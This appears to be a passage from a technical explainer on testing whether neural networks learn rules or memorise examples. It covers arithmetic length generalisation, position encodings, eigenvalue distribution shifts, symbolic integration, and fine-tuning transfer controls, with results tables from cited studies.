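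The input format can cause further problems. Language models split text into tokens, and a longer number may produce a token that never occurred in training. Rescaling can also change the meaning of an input. If the experimenter divides each dataset by its own maximum, 0.5 stands for 50 in a training set that goes up to 100, but for 500 in a test set that goes up to 1,000. Using the training divisor for both avoids this, but then the test inputs are larger than any the network received in training.

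Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated several of these causes. He trained small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, padded with zeros to a fixed length. These sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so the training data include every step of column addition. Other networks also saw the same sums in the layout for three-digit numbers. The scores are averages over five seeds:

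| Test | Example | Two-digit layout only | Both layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sums | 49+07=056 | 92% | 59% |
| Same sums in the longer layout | 049+007=0056 | 0.08% | 44% |
| Three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 | 0.02% | 0% |

Larger numbers did not cause the collapse in the second row, because the only changes are two added zeros in the question and one in the answer. Training on both layouts partly fixed the problem, but the networks still failed on genuine three-digit sums.

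Shintani traced much of the remaining failure to a substitute rule. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1 and equals the carry from the tens. A network that writes the carry there gets every training sum right, but in 241 + 320 it writes 0 instead of 5. The networks' outputs strongly favoured the carry over the correct digit. Extra training on familiar sums did not change this, but the same amount of data aimed at the hundreds digit reversed it.

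After that repair, the networks got the top two digits right in 69% of three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, compared with almost none before. They got the whole answer right in only 3%, because the lower digits were now usually wrong. Measuring only whole-answer accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

### What position encodings do

Some transformers mark where each symbol stands with learned absolute encoding, which gives every position its own vector, adjusted during training. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences of 8 to 16 symbols to copy the symbol a fixed number of places before the end. With this encoding, when the task was to look one place back, accuracy was 100% within the trained lengths and about 7% beyond them; guessing would give 5%. The vectors for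 later positions were untrained, like the embedding of a number that appears in no training problem.

Rotary encoding instead turns a symbol's internal vectors by an angle proportional to its position. When the network compares positions n and t, the effect of position depends only on t − n, so a rule such as "look one place back" applies at every length. In the same experiment, accuracy with rotary encoding fell only to 83% at length 48. Singh and colleagues explain this gradual decline by dilution. If the target receives 1 unit of attention and each of the other L − 1 symbols receives r units on average, the target's share is

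1 / (1 + (L − 1)r).

With r = 0.02, this share fell from 77% at length 16 to 52% at length 48. Attention still peaked at the correct place in every run.

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, found that rotary encoding was the worst of three options for handling new distances. Their test kept the sequence length at 256 and changed only the distance between the symbols to copy and the place to copy them. After training on distances between 15 and 25, networks with no explicit position encoding performed best at other distances. Some information about order is still available to such networks, because each position has access only to earlier symbols. The two studies are compatible, because rotary encoding let a network use a trained distance in a longer sequence but worked poorly for new distances.

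Digits with the same place value are farther apart when the numbers being added are longer. They are five places apart in 1234+5678, and n + 1 places apart for two n-digit numbers. A network that has learned to add two digits and carry can therefore still fail on numbers longer than those in its training data, because it doesn't find the right digits to add.

*Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* reports a failure that occurs even when the numbers stay the same. Small transformers with learned absolute position encodings read addition problems modulo 97 as text. They got 99% right when the problem stood at the beginning, but 0.7% when filler text moved it eight characters later. Training on starting positions from 10 to 70 repaired the failure only within that range. Networks trained this way scored 97 to 98% at positions 16 to 64, but 6% at position 0 and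 8% at position 8.

A variant used ALiBi, an encoding that reduces attention in proportion to distance. It scored between 31 and 40% at every position, so its flat accuracy curve showed that it did the task poorly throughout. A plot of accuracy beyond the trained range should therefore also show accuracy inside it.

### What better encodings achieved

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave each digit a position label counted from the start of its own number. They wrote numbers with the units first, so all units digits shared one label, all tens digits another, and so on. During training, the labels started at a random value from 1 to 100, so the networks trained on labels up to about 120 even though the numbers had at most 20 digits. In the test, the labels started at 1, and the networks reached up to 99% accuracy on sums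 of 100-digit numbers. The networks cannot handle labels that were absent from training, but a wider range of starting values extends the limit.

An earlier method, index hints, puts a letter before each digit. With the units first, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5+a1b6c3=a7b3c9. *Position as Probability* (2025) collects results for this and other methods:

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Test numbers | Answers completely right |
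|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with a learned function of distance | 40 digits | 100 digits | 99% |
| Index hints with rotary encoding | 40 digits | 100 digits | 0% |
| Labels counted from the start of each number | 20 digits | 100 digits | 97.9% |
| Fixed biases on attention | 6 digits | 50 digits | 100% |

Some of these results are best cases. McLeish and colleagues note that the accuracy of networks with index hints ranged from near-perfect on 100-digit numbers to 0% on 90-digit numbers, depending on the random seed. The hints and the shared labels also indicate which digits belong together, so a pass supports the claim that the network learned to add columns and carry, but not that it learned how to line the columns up.

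More recent work has found other ways to extend the range. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw position values at random from a continuous range during training, so that longer test sequences do not use unfamiliar values. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition performed poorly beyond the trained length, but did better when also trained on longer examples of related tasks. Results varied noticeably by seed. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that longer training improved length generalisation in both addition and multiplication, so some failures may only mean that training ended too soon.

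Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, used experiments on a range of tasks to test seven theories of what transformers can compute. They found that different tasks need different encodings and that no theory predicted all the successes and failures. On parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd or even, the transformers could not even fit the training data, so their failure on longer strings was not a problem of extrapolation. Pretrained language models also behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so results for one group may not carry over to the other.

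Partial success is also common. Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Logic*, tested transformers on numerical satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements involving numbers can all be true together. Performance fell notably when the scale of the problems changed, but often stayed well above chance. Such a score rules out pure guessing, but a model could also reach it by using a rule other than the intended one.

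### Shifting the step index

Another test can reveal dependence on position without long inputs. He and Wu trained their networks with cyclic counters on sequences of up to 40 symbols and gave some networks the number of the current step as an extra input. They then took inputs of 31 to 40 symbols and raised the step number by up to 460, as if the network were far into a sequence of 500. The correct answers stayed the same, so any change in the output showed that the network was using the step number.

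The shift changed at most 0.05% of the answers when the networks reversed a string, duplicated it or operated a stack, and they made no errors on these tasks at length 500. The shift changed 33 to 55% of the answers on arithmetic expressions modulo 5, where accuracy at length 500 was 29 to 67%. The test on short inputs thus predicted which networks would fail on long ones.

The shift detects only whether the network depends on the quantity that the experimenter changes. As He and Wu point out, a network with enough internal states can keep its own count of the steps and follow a different rule once the count passes some value. A network that passes therefore still needs to be tested on longer inputs.

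Their networks can also fail on long inputs because of limited memory. The counters repeat after L steps, so a network that is reversing a longer string of random bits eventually retrieves the wrong ones, which are right half the time by chance. For a string of n bits, with n greater than L, the expected accuracy is

(L + (n − L)/2) / n,

or 75% when L = 60 and n = 120. The measured scores followed this curve closely. He and Wu then gave the same networks larger counters, without retraining, and they reversed strings of a million symbols without error. The low scores had come from the size of the memory, while the learned procedure was correct.

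### Controls that separate the causes

An experimenter can separate layout, column position, number size and carries by adding them one at a time. For a network trained on all two-digit sums, tests in a four-digit layout could include:

| Test sum | What is new |
|---|---|
| 0049 + 0007 | The layout only |
| 4900 + 0700 | The same digits and carries, in higher columns |
| 4121 + 0352 | More nonzero digits, but no carries |
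| 4999 + 0001 | A carry that passes through three columns |

If the network fails on the first sum, its failures on the others are not evidence about its arithmetic. A comparison of short and long sums should also match them for difficulty, for example by using sums with the same number of carries. Changing the mix of carries while keeping the length fixed is a separate test.

Every position and token in the test should also occur in training. To cover the positions, the experimenter can place short problems at random points in a text as long as the longest test problem, or start the position labels at random values. Each digit should also appear in every column, because Shintani's networks had never needed a hundreds digit above 1. If these changes add training examples, another network should receive the same number of extra examples without the new positions, so that more training alone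 cannot explain an improvement.

The training range must also contain every situation that can arise in the procedure. He and Wu worked out the shortest sufficient length for several tasks, such as 2 symbols for reversal and 9 for binary addition. In one experiment, they retrained networks on inputs of at most 3, 5, 10 or 20 symbols. All 72 runs fitted their training data, but the 21 runs whose maximum was below the sufficient length all failed to extrapolate.

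For whole-number answers, it helps to report accuracy for each digit, counted from the units, alongside accuracy on complete answers. If accuracy per digit stays at 99% while accuracy on complete answers falls, the cause may simply be that longer answers have more digits to get right. A sudden drop at one digit position suggests that the network wasn't trained on that position or that it learned a substitute for the intended rule. McLeish and colleagues reported accuracy on a grid with the length of one operand on each axis, which also shows failures when the operands differ in length.

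Xu and colleagues used percentage error for real-valued answers because their test ranges differed in size. An error of 1 is large when the correct answer is 2 but negligible when it is a million. Percentage error becomes unstable when the correct answer is close to zero, so the plot should also show absolute error.

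## Testing on a different distribution of problems

Test problems can differ from training problems without being larger or longer. A distribution gives the probability of each possible input, and its support is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely. The overlap between a training set and a test is the share of training examples that fall in the region the test covers.

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" both for test problems that are rare in training and for test problems that are excluded from it. Suppose a program generates addition problems modulo 97, picking each number independently with a 90% chance that it is below 50. Both numbers are then 50 or above in 1% of problems. A test made up only of such pairs has a very different distribution from the training set but lies within its support, and 100,000 training problems would include about 1,000 such pairs. If the program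 never puts two numbers of 50 or above in the same training problem, the training and test sets have no problems in common.

If the network fails in the first design, its performance depends on how often it saw that kind of problem in training. Passing is only weak evidence that it learned the rule, because it may have learned to solve that kind of problem from those 1,000 examples. Only the second design can support a claim about a kind of problem that was absent from training.

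### Eigenvalues of random matrices

An n × n matrix turns a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers. For some lists, the result is a multiple of the original, and the multiplier is an eigenvalue of the matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A symmetric matrix, which stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped, has n real eigenvalues, counting repeated ones separately.

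Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, trained transformers to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 symmetric matrices with random entries between −10 and 10. An answer counted as correct if its total error was below 2%. The networks scored 100% on new matrices of the same kind, but their accuracy fell to zero on matrices with smaller entries. The rule is no harder to apply to these matrices, because dividing every entry of a matrix by a number divides its eigenvalues by the same number.

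All these test matrices lie inside the training support. However, a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix has 15 independent entries, and it is rare for all of them to be small at once. The share of training matrices with every entry between −4 and 4, for example, is 0.4¹⁵. The expected numbers below assume 40 million training matrices, about what Charton's networks needed to reach 99%:

| Range of test entries | Expected training matrices in that range | Accuracy |
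|---|---|---|
| −6 to 6 | 19,000 | 96% |
| −4 to 4 | 43 | 54% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.6 | 12% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.001 | 0% |

Accuracy fell as the number of training examples in the test range decreased, even though the support stayed the same. An experimenter therefore needs to count the training examples in the test range as well as state the support.

Charton also varied the eigenvalues themselves. In large random matrices of this kind, a histogram of the eigenvalues has the shape of a semicircle. To produce other shapes, he replaced the eigenvalues with numbers from another distribution and rebuilt the matrix. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained one network on each of seven kinds of matrix and tested it on all seven. The Gaussian kind has bell-shaped eigenvalues, and the Laplace kind has a sharper peak and more extreme values. The last three kinds have only positive eigenvalues.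 These are the accuracies for six of the networks on 5 × 5 matrices, in per cent, with one column for each network:

| Tested on | Trained on semicircle | Trained on uniform | Trained on Gaussian | Trained on Laplace | Trained on positive semicircle | Trained on positive Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
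| Gaussian | 36 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| Laplace | 39 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| Positive semicircle | 1 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive Laplace | 5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 2 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The semicircle network did well only on the kind of matrix it was trained on, while the Laplace network scored 100% on every kind. Networks trained on matrices with positive eigenvalues scored 0 to 5% on the four kinds whose eigenvalues can have either sign. Charton notes that this is roughly the share of matrices in those test sets whose eigenvalues are all positive. If each of the five eigenvalues is independently as likely to be positive as negative, that share is 1/32, or about 3%.

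The semicircle network's low scores are another case where the training and test distributions share support. Its training matrices had Gaussian entries, which can in principle produce any symmetric matrix. But well under 1 in 1,000 of these 5 × 5 matrices have only positive eigenvalues, and the network scored 1% on the positive semicircle test.

It isn't clear why the Gaussian and Laplace sets work so well. Charton considered whether they might teach the network more because they contain more extreme cases. A check on matrix inversion went against this idea, because the set with the fewest extreme cases generalised about as well as the other two.

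### What remains of the case against interpolation

Charton concluded that perfect scores on positive matrices rule out interpolation between memorised examples. He reasoned that the training and test sets hardly overlap, since only 0.4% (1/2⁸) of 8 × 8 Gaussian or Laplace matrices and 0.1% (1/2¹⁰) of 10 × 10 ones have all eigenvalues positive. But the networks trained on 36 million examples, so about 140,000 of the 8 × 8 training matrices, or 35,000 of the 10 × 10 ones, were positive. The test therefore changed the distribution of matrices but stayed within the range covered in training, so the small percentages cannot rule out interpolation.

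Some of Charton's other results are better evidence. On the positive semicircle test for 5 × 5 matrices, the Gaussian network reached 99% accuracy after 2.1 million training examples, of which about 66,000 would have had only positive eigenvalues. A network trained only on the test distribution needed 4.5 million examples. The Gaussian network must therefore have learned much of what it needed from matrices whose eigenvalues had mixed signs. This counts against lookup memorisation and against interpolation among positive examples alone. It doesn't exclude interpolation in general, because eigenvalues change gradually with the entries, so a network could interpolate from matrices with one slightly negative eigenvalue to nearby matrices with none.

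Simple interpolation is also difficult because the matrices have many dimensions. An 8 × 8 symmetric matrix has 36 independent entries. Splitting the range of each entry in two gives 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) combinations, or about 1,900 for every training matrix. Copying the answer of the nearest training matrix would rarely be accurate to within a few per cent. A kernel method might do better, and running one on the same matrices would show by how much.

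The Marchenko–Pastur matrices come closer to a test outside the training data. Charton made them by multiplying a random matrix by its own transpose, which produces large positive eigenvalues. A calculation shows how unusual they are, assuming that the Gaussian and Laplace sets had the same eigenvalue spread as the semicircle set. The sum of the eigenvalues of a typical n × n Marchenko–Pastur matrix then lies n standard deviations above the training average:

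| Size | Distance from training average | Gaussian network | Laplace network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 standard deviations | 99% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 standard deviations | 41% | 97% |
| 10 × 10 | 10 standard deviations | 3% | 74% |

In the Gaussian set, a sum five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million matrices. The network therefore scored 99% in a region with almost no training examples, which is stronger evidence than its scores on the other positive sets. But if it had learned that halving a matrix halves its eigenvalues, it could treat these matrices as enlarged copies of familiar ones. The fall in the Gaussian scores suggests the network learned an approximation that becomes less accurate farther from the training examples, although the difficulty of handling larger matrices may also have contributed.

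Charton also used training on mixtures of matrix sizes as evidence against memorisation. His networks reached only 25% accuracy on 10 × 10 matrices when they trained on that size alone, but learned them from a mixture of sizes, which should be harder to memorise. Deeper networks in the same paper learned 10 × 10 matrices without the mixture, so the first failure was partly due to network depth.

An experimenter could test the original claim directly by removing every matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive from the 8 × 8 training set, then training again and repeating the positive test. The removal would discard only 0.4% of the data. Also removing matrices with exactly one negative eigenvalue would discard another 3% and leave a gap between the training and test sets.

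### Clues left by the problem generator

The way a problem is generated can also leave clues to its answer. The best-known example comes from symbolic integration, the task of finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. Integration is hard and differentiation is easy, so an easy way to generate a problem is to choose the answer first and differentiate it.

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used three generators. The forward generator wrote a random formula and asked SymPy, a computer algebra program, to integrate it. The backward generator wrote a random formula as the answer and differentiated it to get the problem. The third combined known integrals using integration by parts. The networks could propose 50 answers to each problem, and one correct answer was enough:

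| Trained on | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by-parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Forward-generated problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50, while backward-generated problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21. Lample and Charton conclude that a network trained on backward problems learns that integration shortens formulas, which is wrong for forward problems. They attribute the low scores to how they generated the data rather than to a failure to generalise. But a network that relies on the expected length of the answer is following a substitute rule, even if it learned that rule because of how the data was generated.

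Unfamiliar lengths probably account for part of the drop. The longest forward training problem had 69 symbols, slightly fewer than the average backward problem. Much of the backward test was therefore longer than anything the forward network had trained on, so its score reflects both the change of generator and extrapolation to longer inputs. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing only problems and answers of matching length.

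The forward network solved some integrals that SymPy could not. The network's training set excluded integrals that SymPy failed to solve, so it contained none of these problems. Lample and Charton give examples but no success rate.

They also reported that their network outperformed the program Mathematica, by 98.4% to 84.0%, on 500 backward problems. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, objected that this test covers a narrow class, in which very long formulas have much shorter integrals. He also suggested that the order of factors could give away the answer. The derivative of sin(sin(sin x)), for example, is

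cos(sin(sin x)) · cos(sin x) · cos x.

A differentiation program will probably write the three factors in the same order every time, so a network could learn to use that order to find the answer. The factors can appear in six orders, and Davis suspected that the network might do worse on the other five. Shuffling the factors in the test problems would check this, because it doesn't change the integral.

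Similar formulas in the training and test sets are another problem. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) cites an analysis that replaced every coefficient with the same placeholder, and concludes that the training and test formulas are far too similar to count as independent. If 3cos(5x) is in the training set and 4cos(5x) is in the test set, the network can answer by changing a coefficient. Putting all formulas that differ only in their coefficients in the same set solves this, as it does for mirrored pairs in addition.

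Clues can also remain in widely used datasets. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) describes a task in which a model chooses the order in which an algorithm processes the variables of a polynomial problem. Three variables have six possible orders, but in the usual problem collection one order is the best choice far more often than the others. Shafiq and colleagues report that all the pre-2023 studies they reviewed overlooked this imbalance. Always choosing the order that is most often best is therefore an essential baseline for this task.

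### Small changes to solved problems

Welleck, West and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested Lample and Charton's network trained on all three generators. With ten proposed answers per problem, it scored between 95.6 and 99.6% on the original test sets. Welleck and colleagues then changed coefficients within the trained range and added together problems that the network had already solved. The failure rates below count only its first answer:

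| Problem | Failures |
|---|---|
| kx, with k from 1 to 100 | 0% |
| k·cos(mx), with k and m from 1 to 100 | 28% |
| kx⁴², with k from 1 to 100 | 46% |
| Sum of two solved powers of x | 85% |
| Sum of two solved validation problems | 15% |
| Sum of four solved validation problems | 79% |

The network integrated 26x⁴² correctly but not 88x⁴², although both need the same rule. For 17cos(83x), it gave sin(83x)/17 instead of 17sin(83x)/83. This answer has the right form but the wrong coefficient, so the network may have learned the integration step without learning to divide the coefficients. Scoring the form and the coefficient separately would distinguish these two abilities.

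The network also made errors that division doesn't explain. It integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly on their own, but for their sum it gave x²⁰⁵/205. The sums of validation problems combined only short formulas, to keep their total length within the range used in training. A network that reliably applied the sum rule of integration would have solved far more of these sums.

Welleck and colleagues also checked whether the network gave correct answers a high probability but failed to output them. They generated 500 answers from it for some of the simple problems. When a correct answer was among them, it often had a very low probability, while the first, wrong answer had a probability of about 0.92. A better search among the network's answers would therefore not have helped much.

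The researchers suspect that training covered each type of problem too thinly. The training set was huge, but there are so many possible formulas that any one type, such as k·cos(mx), appears with relatively few combinations of coefficients. The ordinary test set covers each type just as thinly, so it missed these failures. In a sample of the training data, 99.4% of positive integers were between 1 and 100 and only 0.2% were between 100 and 200. With larger coefficients, the failure rate on exponential and trigonometric functions approached 100%, although the training distribution could still produce such numbers.

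### Controlled shifts in a complete set of formulas

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) tests a transformer that receives 1,000 inputs with their outputs and has to write a formula that produces the outputs from the inputs. The researchers generated every valid formula in x with up to six operations, about seven million in total, so they could measure how far each test problem was from the training problems.

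Their first experiment kept the support the same and changed only how often different kinds of formula appeared. One training set favoured variety in the structure of the formulas, another favoured variety in their outputs, and a third sampled across both. The scores are the percentages that the network got right on its first attempt:

| Trained for variety in | Structure test | Output test | Combined test |
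|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 18.4 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Outputs | 10.6 | 30.5 | 9.9 |
| Both | 19.5 | 18.9 | 19.3 |

The network trained for varied outputs had the highest score on its own test, but its score fell by about two thirds on the other tests. Testing it only on its own distribution would have made it look like the best of the three.

In the second experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained the network on the 80% of formulas closest to the centre of the collection and tested it on the outer 20%. When they measured closeness by outputs, accuracy was 13.1% on both inner and outer formulas. When they measured it by structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% on inner formulas to 13.0% on outer ones. Whether two sets of formulas overlap can therefore depend on whether they are compared by outputs or by structure. A formula can have outputs unlike any in training and still use a familiar structure,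 and the network performed much better with unfamiliar outputs, relative to its accuracy on inner formulas, than with unfamiliar structures.

However, the outer formulas may simply be harder. Both scores come from networks trained on the inner region, and comparing them with the score of a network trained on the outer region would show how much of the drop is due to the shift. The scoring also accepted any formula with the right outputs, so a network tested on x + sin x can pass by reproducing sin x + x if that formula was in its training set.

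In the first experiment, the out-of-distribution problems that the networks solved were on average closer to a training example than those they failed. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as interpolation between known formulas. The pattern fits that interpretation, but it could also arise if unusual formulas are harder for a network that builds its answers from parts.

A more direct check is to count how often the network writes something new. Sato and Sato (2025), in *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Memorization Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, trained a transformer on 100,000 formulas for a similar task. They then gave it data from 150 formulas whose structures, ignoring constants, were absent from training. Only 2.90% of its outputs had a structure outside the training set, although all the correct structures were outside it. Its formulas also fitted the data much worse than they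 did for a comparison set drawn without this restriction. The network trained for 1,000 passes through a fairly small collection, which may have made it more likely to reuse what it had stored.

### Running the test

The experimenter should first write down which numbers, answers and ways of writing the problems can occur in the training set and which can occur in the test set. Two sets of matrices may have the same range of entries but eigenvalues with different signs, and two sets of integrals may use the same functions but have answers of different lengths.

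The experimenter should next count the training examples inside the test region. If a single example falls there with probability p, a training set of N examples will contain about Np of them, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−Np). With p = 0.4% and N = 1,000, that chance is about 2%. If the claim requires disjoint sets, the experimenter should remove these examples and near neighbours from the training set rather than assume they are too rare to appear. For a shared-support test, where training examples can fall in the test region, the report should give their count next to the score.

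Each network should then be tested on the other's distribution. Charton's Laplace network scored 100% on positive matrices, but his positive networks scored no more than 5% on Laplace matrices, so testing in only one direction would have been misleading.

Finally, another network of the same design should train on the test distribution itself, with the same number of examples. Its score indicates what is achievable without any shift. Charton's results include all four possible outcomes:

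| Example | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the test distribution | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace to semicircle, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | The network copes with the shift |
| Semicircle to uniform, 5 × 5 | 34% | 100% | The shift causes the failure |
| Positive semicircle to Marchenko–Pastur, 8 × 8 | 0% | 20% | The test is hard even without a shift |
| Laplace to Marchenko–Pastur, 8 × 8 | 97% | 20% | The other distribution is better for training |

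This comparison network's score is meant as an upper limit, but another network exceeds it in the last row. The 8 × 8 semicircle network scored 0% on every test, including the one from its own training distribution, after 36 million examples. Its zeros on the other distributions are therefore evidence of too little training rather than of a failure to generalise.

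## Transfer after fine-tuning

A network that has learned a rule should need few examples to learn a related task that depends on the same rule. For example, a network that computes sums modulo 97 might learn subtraction modulo 97 from a few hundred examples, while one that has memorised the sums would have to learn subtraction almost from scratch. The experimenter tests this by fine-tuning the network on the new task and counting how many examples it needs. Unlike the earlier tests, this one requires the network to give a different kind of answer from the kind it was trained to give.

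### The protocol and its controls

The experimenter prepares several fine-tuning sets, each twice as large as the one before, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the trained network on each. Plotting the error on a fixed test set against the number of fine-tuning examples gives a learning curve. The experimenter also fine-tunes two control networks of the same design on the same sets. The from-scratch control starts from random weights. The shuffled control first trains on the original inputs with their answers randomly reassigned, for as long as the main network trained on the correct answers. This trains it to produce answers for the same inputs, but without a rule to learn.

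The saving compares the networks at a fixed level of error:

saving = examples the control needs / examples the trained network needs

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the test error on subtraction modulo 97 after fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning pairs | First trained on addition | First trained on shuffled sums | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12% | 78% | 96% |
| 500 | 5% | 55% | 90% |
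| 1,000 | 2% | 24% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The network trained on correct sums needs 500 pairs to reach 5% error, the shuffled control needs 2,000, and the from-scratch control needs 4,000. Training on correct sums therefore reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 8 compared with starting from scratch. Shuffled training also halves the number, so the correct sums account for a factor of 4. Even this factor could come from learning something less than the rule, such as which numbers are neighbours.

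The saving depends on the chosen error level. At 2%, the from-scratch control has not reached that level with 4,000 pairs, so we know only that the saving is more than 4. It is best to choose the error level in advance and publish the whole curves.

Each network needs its own search for a good learning rate, because a rate that suits random starting weights may ruin trained ones. The labels used in this search should count towards the total number of labels. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuning with 25 labels per orbit for training and another 50 for validation, so the experiment uses 75 labels per orbit.

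A further check is to fine-tune all three networks on a task that the rule can't help with, such as learning random answers to new inputs. If the network trained on addition also learns this task faster than the others, part of its advantage doesn't depend on the rule.

### What random answers can teach

The shuffled control is necessary because training on random answers can make a network learn faster later. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained image networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, then on 25,000 different photographs. In one setup, these networks learned the new photographs faster than networks that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random.

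Larger weights can cause such a speed-up by themselves, because they change the effective size of the training steps. Maennel and colleagues therefore scaled the weights back to their original overall size before the second stage, and the advantage remained. They traced much of the advantage to the early layers, whose weights had adapted to the main directions of variation in the images. In a small network, they chose starting weights for three layers from the statistics of the images, without training on labels. After 100 training steps, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% for ordinary random weights. The gain matched that from copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels.

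Training on random labels can also slow later learning. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the same kind of network learned the new photographs more slowly than one trained from scratch. Many units in its later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding once the task changed. A trained network may therefore beat the shuffled control only because training on shuffled labels harmed the control, so it should beat the from-scratch control as well.

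These experiments used photographs and measured training speed at a fixed number of examples, so we can't infer from them how large the effect is for numerical tasks. It may be small when every number is an abstract symbol and all pairs are equally common, since such inputs have little structure to adapt to. Matrices, orbits and numbers written in digits have more structure.

### New coefficient ranges in differential equations

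The clearest learning curves for a numerical rule come from differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change. In *Towards Foundation Models for Scientific Machine Learning*, Subramanian, Bhimji and colleagues (2023) trained networks to solve the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature of a plate with heat sources. Each network received a map of the sources and the equation's coefficients, and had to produce a map of the temperatures. One coefficient, e, sets how many times more easily heat spreads in one direction than at right angles to it.

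The first stage of training used 32,768 examples with e between 1 and 5. Subramanian and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on four other ranges and compared it with networks trained from scratch:

| New range of e | Relation to the trained range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.5 | Inside | Very low error at once, and fine-tuning adds nothing |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | Overlapping | Low error at once, and fine-tuning lowers it further |
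| 5 to 10 | Just outside | Error of 0.01 after about 64 examples, compared with about 8,000 from scratch |
| 10 to 20 | Far outside | High error with few examples, but still lower than from scratch |

The saving in the third row is about 125. It shrank as the fine-tuning set grew, and almost disappeared when that set was as large as the original training set. We should expect this even if the network has learned the rule, because with enough examples the control learns the task too. We therefore can't use large fine-tuning sets to tell whether a network has learned the rule or memorised its examples.

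The saving in examples also depends on the size of the network. With about 64,000 weights, neither the trained network nor the control got below an error of 0.01 with any number of examples, so there is no saving to measure at that error. Because the network's capacity caused this limit, the lack of a saving is not evidence about what the network had learned.

Subramanian and colleagues obtained the impressive factor of 125 by comparing only with networks trained from scratch. Solutions of the Poisson equation are smooth and look broadly similar for e = 4 and e = 6. A network could save many examples by learning what solutions usually look like, or by interpolating between solutions and then slightly adjusting the result. The poor results for e between 10 and 20 are consistent with an approximation that becomes less accurate with distance, although Subramanian and colleagues note that these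 problems are also inherently harder.

Changing the equation is a stronger test than changing a coefficient. *Residuals Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a design that trains a network on three equations, then evaluates it on new coefficient ranges and on five other equations, including two versions of the equations for fluid flow. One of the five, Darcy flow, also has different boundary conditions. If a network fails on it, the experimenter needs another test to tell whether the equation or the boundary conditions caused the failure.

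### From orbits to forces

The best-known failure of transfer comes from planetary motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, modelled their experiment on the step from Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, to Newton, who explained them by a force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The question was whether a network trained only to predict positions would find it easy to learn forces.

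Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was a sequence of 1,000 observations of the positions of the sun and up to ten planets. The network's predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, which makes a high R² easier to achieve, but the network also outperformed a baseline that repeats the last position. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

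They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, using the true forces at 1% of the positions. The predicted forces at the other positions were poor. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas:

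| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

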